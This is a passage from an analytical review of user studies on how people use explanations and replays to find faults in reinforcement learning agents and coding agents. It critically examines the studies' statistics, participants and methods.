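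The 27 unplanted faults are closer to what a developer would look for, but only the opinion of other practitioners confirms them. Undoing all the reported decisions raised the agents' success rate from 20.6% to 62.3%. Much of that gain may have come from undoing faults the researchers had planted, which accounted for 61 of the 94 reports.

Wu and colleagues also claim that LangXRL helps developers find an agent's limitations and helps end users know when to rely on it. The direct evidence for both claims is ratings on a seven-point scale. The median was 6 for LangXRL and 5 for the other tool on both questions.

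The seven developers and seven end users then took control of one car, or one unit in the battle, alongside the agents. After using LangXRL, they reached their destinations in 90.3% of drives and won 65.2% of battles, compared with 68.4% and 51.5% after using the other tool. (These gains of 21.9 and 13.7 percentage points don't match the 25.1% and 16.9% in the paper's abstract.) People who cooperate well with an agent may understand it better, but nobody asked the participants whether the agents were good enough to use.

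### A routine for reviewing decisions

People may also miss faults because they have no method for looking. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI’s Faults with AAR/AI*, tested a version of the after-action review, a debriefing that the US Army devised to assess human decisions. It has seven steps:

1. A facilitator explains the domain.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
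3. For each decision, the facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen.
4. The person assessing the agent says what did happen.
5. They say why it happened.
6. They write down what they learned from that decision.
7. At the end, they draw lessons from all the decisions together.

The agent played a StarCraft II game in which two sides send troops along two lanes for up to 40 rounds. All participants had relevant domain knowledge and could see the game and a full explanation of the agent's reasoning, but only one group followed the review.

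The group with the review found significantly more bugs and reported them more precisely. It did better on every bug and was, on average, almost six times as likely to find a given one. Taken literally, this means people without the review found a typical bug less than about 17% of the time, since six times any higher share would exceed 100%. If so, most people got little from a full explanation when they had to work out how to use it themselves.

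In earlier studies by Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, participants said the review helped them organise their thoughts. The controlled experiment is stronger evidence because it counted what people found.

Khanna and colleagues distinguish failures from faults. A failure is a decision that the user considers inadequate, and a fault is the mistaken reasoning behind it. If a robot vacuum falls down the stairs because it treated the top step as floor, the fall is the failure and the mistake about the step is the fault. Knowing the fault lets a developer expect trouble at every staircase, rather than just block off the one where the vacuum fell. Because failures depend on the user's standards, two careful reviewers can disagree about whether a decision was a failure.

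### Ranking damaged agents

Software engineers sometimes put faults in a program on purpose to check whether their tests detect them. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to agents in *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?* They made six altered agents, or mutants, that played games similar to tic-tac-toe, and asked 10 people to rank them. Participants followed an adapted after-action review and could use three interactive explanations, one of which showed how the agent had scored each possible move at every turn.

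A ranking can be partly right, so the researchers propose counting how many agents are in exactly the right place and measuring how far the others are from their true ranks. On average, someone who ordered six agents at random would put one in the right place, and each agent would be about 1.9 places from its true rank.

Dodge and colleagues report that people ranked the agents well overall but needed more discriminating explanations to separate agents of similar skill. They call this discriminating power explanation resolution, after the resolution of a microscope. The study was mainly qualitative and had ten participants, so it is better evidence that the task is workable than of how accurate people usually are. Even a perfect ranking doesn't show whether the best agent is fit for release.

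### Finding the cause of a failure

Sometimes an agent has obviously failed, and the hard part is explaining why. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, by Singh and colleagues (2025), tested this with 70 people recruited online. The agents had to make coffee in a small game world, following made-up recipes with ingredients such as lava so that participants couldn't rely on their knowledge of real coffee. Each agent had trained in a world that never changed, and it ran into trouble when the researchers then moved, blocked or removed an object.

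Everyone saw a video of the attempt and four snapshots from it. The explanation group also saw a picture beside each snapshot showing how the world should have looked for the agent to act correctly. These pictures came from a neural network trained on the agent's experience in reverse order, so that it could work backwards from a desired result to the situation that should have come before it.

Participants then picked one of four objects and one of four phrases to say what had happened to it. Only one of the 16 combinations was right, so guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time.

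| What the researchers did | Correct with explanations | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Moved an essential object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Removed an essential object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed a non-essential object | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The differences are large and all statistically significant. Each participant answered only once per situation, so repeated answers from the same person can't have distorted any of the four tests. Few of the tools covered so far have produced such a clear benefit.

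The tool suited this kind of failure very well because participants could look for differences between what the agent expected and what was there. That works when the agent's surroundings have changed since training. It probably wouldn't help with the vacuum that has always mistaken the stairs for floor, because the vacuum's expectations would match its surroundings. Participants also knew in advance that something had gone wrong and were given a short list of answers that included the right one.

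People had the most trouble when the missing object wasn't needed for the recipe, perhaps because they assumed that an agent would depend only on what its task requires. The Pong agents that rely on the opponent's paddle show that this isn't always true.

Participants rated their own satisfaction, trust and mental effort, and the explanation group gave better ratings on all three. Higher trust would be a questionable benefit if people were rating the agents, because every agent they watched had run into trouble. But one survey statement was about being wary of "the tool", so they may have been rating the error report instead.

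### Recognising the safer agent

In *xSRL*, Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked whether people could tell when an agent had become safer. The agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker forced it to take harmful actions. The researchers compared the unprotected agent with three protected versions made with different safety methods.

The 270 participants were students from various subjects and people recruited online. Each saw one of three displays. The first showed two numbers for a situation, the expected reward and the expected cost of breaking a safety rule. The second was a graph with boxes for groups of similar states and arrows for the agent's actions. The third, xSRL, added the two numbers to the same kind of graph.

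Participants answered questions about what the agent would do, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. They also judged which of two agents was safer. The last row of the table averages the published results for the three safety methods.

| Correct answers | Numbers | Graph | xSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the unprotected agent | 48.1% | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| Questions about the protected agents | 68.9% | 73.7% | 77.4% |
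| Choice of the safer agent | 70.0% | 84.4% | 81.1% |

All of these results come from questions with right answers, although Shefin and colleagues call the choice of the safer agent subjective. Only people's confidence in that choice was self-rated.

Shefin and colleagues conclude that xSRL was the most effective display, but their results don't clearly show that it beat the plain graph. For protected agents, xSRL led by 3.7 percentage points, or 10 answers out of 270, which is about one standard error even if every answer were independent. The plain graph did slightly better when participants chose the safer agent. The evidence for using either graph instead of the numbers alone is stronger.

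Participants may also have identified the safer agent from the videos rather than the displays, since they had all watched the unprotected agent fail under attack and the protected one succeed. No group saw only the videos, which would have shown how much the displays added. The graphs were also only a rough guide to the protected agents, matching about a third of their actions.

### Who took part, and what developers look at

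These studies recruited very different people:

| Task | Participants |
|---|---|
| Finding overridden decisions | 7 developers |
| Finding bugs in a StarCraft II agent | People with knowledge of the domain |
| Finding a trigger | 13 graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning |
| Finding the cause of a failure | 70 people recruited online |
| Recognising the safer agent | 270 students and people recruited online |

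We can't tell how much expertise helps by comparing the developers' 87.1% with the online participants' 64.9%, because the tasks, tools and chance levels were all different. Wu and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison, since their developers and end users took the same driving and battle tests. But they published only the combined results, and with seven people in each group, they could have detected only a very large difference.

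Before designing their tool, Wu and colleagues interviewed 10 practitioners who often used explanations on projects such as recommender systems, wind farms and self-driving cars. One said that engineers watch the agent and pick out decisions that seem irrational. Another said it was hard to tell a bad decision from a correct one that was too sophisticated to follow. A third described cars that kept crashing in roundabouts. The team already knew from the crashes that something was wrong, and the explanations helped them find the cause. They indicated that the agent mistook a roundabout for an intersection and couldn't find the traffic lights, so the team built a separate module for roundabouts.

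*MyoInteract* (Bhattarai, Selder and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for training agents to control the muscles of simulated people, who try out designs such as touchscreens. At a workshop, 12 researchers in human–computer interaction used it to train and assess agents. They relied on success rates, attempt lengths, the separate parts of the reward, and loss curves, which plot the error that training tries to reduce. Several also found videos an intuitive way to see how well the agent performed. But eight of the 12 were novices in reinforcement learning, and the tool itself displayed these measures, so the workshop is weak evidence of what experienced developers consult.

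The experience of the tool's makers may be a better guide. They first built some of the detailed measures for their own debugging. Separate success rates for each target could reveal that the fourth target in a sequence was out of reach, which an overall score would hide. Videos revealed jittery movements and unnatural postures that were hard to see in the numbers.

If developers usually work this way, most of the user studies gave people only part of the evidence a developer would have. Participants typically saw clips or explanations without the scores, which a developer could use to decide which clips to watch.

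### Do results from crowd workers apply to developers?

The best argument for applying them is that expertise can't supply information that a tool leaves out. If every clip shows the vacuum starting in the hall, neither an engineer nor a crowd worker can see what it does in the bedroom. Experience has made little difference in some tests. In the goal-identification study by Towers and colleagues, people with AI experience did no better than other participants, and familiarity with formal methods was only weakly related to accuracy in reading temporal logic.

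A developer who notices that every clip starts in the hall can test the vacuum in the bedroom, whereas participants in these experiments usually had to answer from what was on the screen. Developers also know what the reward was and where the agent trained, and they may have unlearned preconceptions that some crowd workers hold, such as that an agent that does well in one place will do well everywhere.

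Expertise might change which tool works best. In the Pacman study by Huber and colleagues, the few participants with a background in AI chose better with saliency maps, though this could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, a tool that fails with crowd workers could still be useful to developers, so it would be a mistake to choose a developer's tool based on crowd workers' results.

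A lay person can also know more about the agent's domain than a developer does. Khanna and colleagues recruited people who knew the domain because they can recognise a poor decision there. A driving instructor might spot a dangerous lane change that an engineer would miss, while the engineer might guess which part of the reward caused it. Developers may also be more inclined to give an agent the benefit of the doubt. The practitioner who couldn't tell bad decisions from sophisticated ones had a reason to do so, and someone who has spent months building an agent could have a stronger one.

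Crowd results are most likely to apply to developers when the tool hides information that anyone would need and the developer can't run further tests. The accuracy figures are the least likely to carry over, because we can infer little about how an engineer would do with a week and a simulator from a crowd worker who gets 65% right after a three-minute look.

### Judging coding agents from replays

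Many people now judge a different kind of agent at work, the coding agent, which is a language model that edits a program's files and runs commands at a user's request. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) studied whether replays help people choose between these agents.

The researchers' system reads a recorded session and lists what the user wanted, what would satisfy them and what led them to make each request. A language model then plays the user and replies to whatever a new agent does. Resending the user's old messages wouldn't work, because the new agent may do something that makes them irrelevant.

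Sixteen users of coding agents each supplied one of their own sessions. They first predicted how three named agents would rank on it. Then they read replays of up to three turns per agent, with the names hidden, and ranked the agents again. Fourteen people changed their ranking, and ten changed their first choice.

Those numbers are almost exactly what chance would produce. There are six ways to rank three agents, so if the second ranking had nothing to do with the first, five in six people (about 13 of the 16) would change their order and two in three (about 11) would change their first choice. The replays may have corrected expectations that were no better than guesses, or they may have been too short for people to judge the agents reliably. To tell which, the researchers would have to compare the rankings with how well the agents did on each person's task, and the paper's main text doesn't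 report such a comparison for these participants.

Fifteen participants agreed that the replays had taught them something about the agents. Twelve concluded that a smaller, cheaper model was enough for their session, which could save them money if they are right.

*From Review to Reuse* (2026) describes a study closer to validation, in which people who use AI agents at least weekly watch a reproduced run of a workplace task and judge whether the agent completed it successfully. One group reviews the run as a chat, and the other can also see it as a workflow.

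Researchers can measure how good a Pacman agent is by running it thousands of times on the same game, but a coding session is a one-off task, and the user's replies affect the result. In the replays, a simulated user wrote those replies, and participants said that 49% of them sounded like their own and another 38% partly did. An agent could therefore look worse because of replies that its real user would not have given.

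Crowd workers in the game studies also judged agents by a score that the researchers had chosen, while users of coding agents know what they wanted from their own session and can inspect the code. These users may care about more than the result. One participant liked an agent because it "listened to what I had to say", while another agent kept steering the work towards its own ideas. Coding agents also describe their work, and a user who trusts that description without checking it may miss a fault that running the program would reveal.
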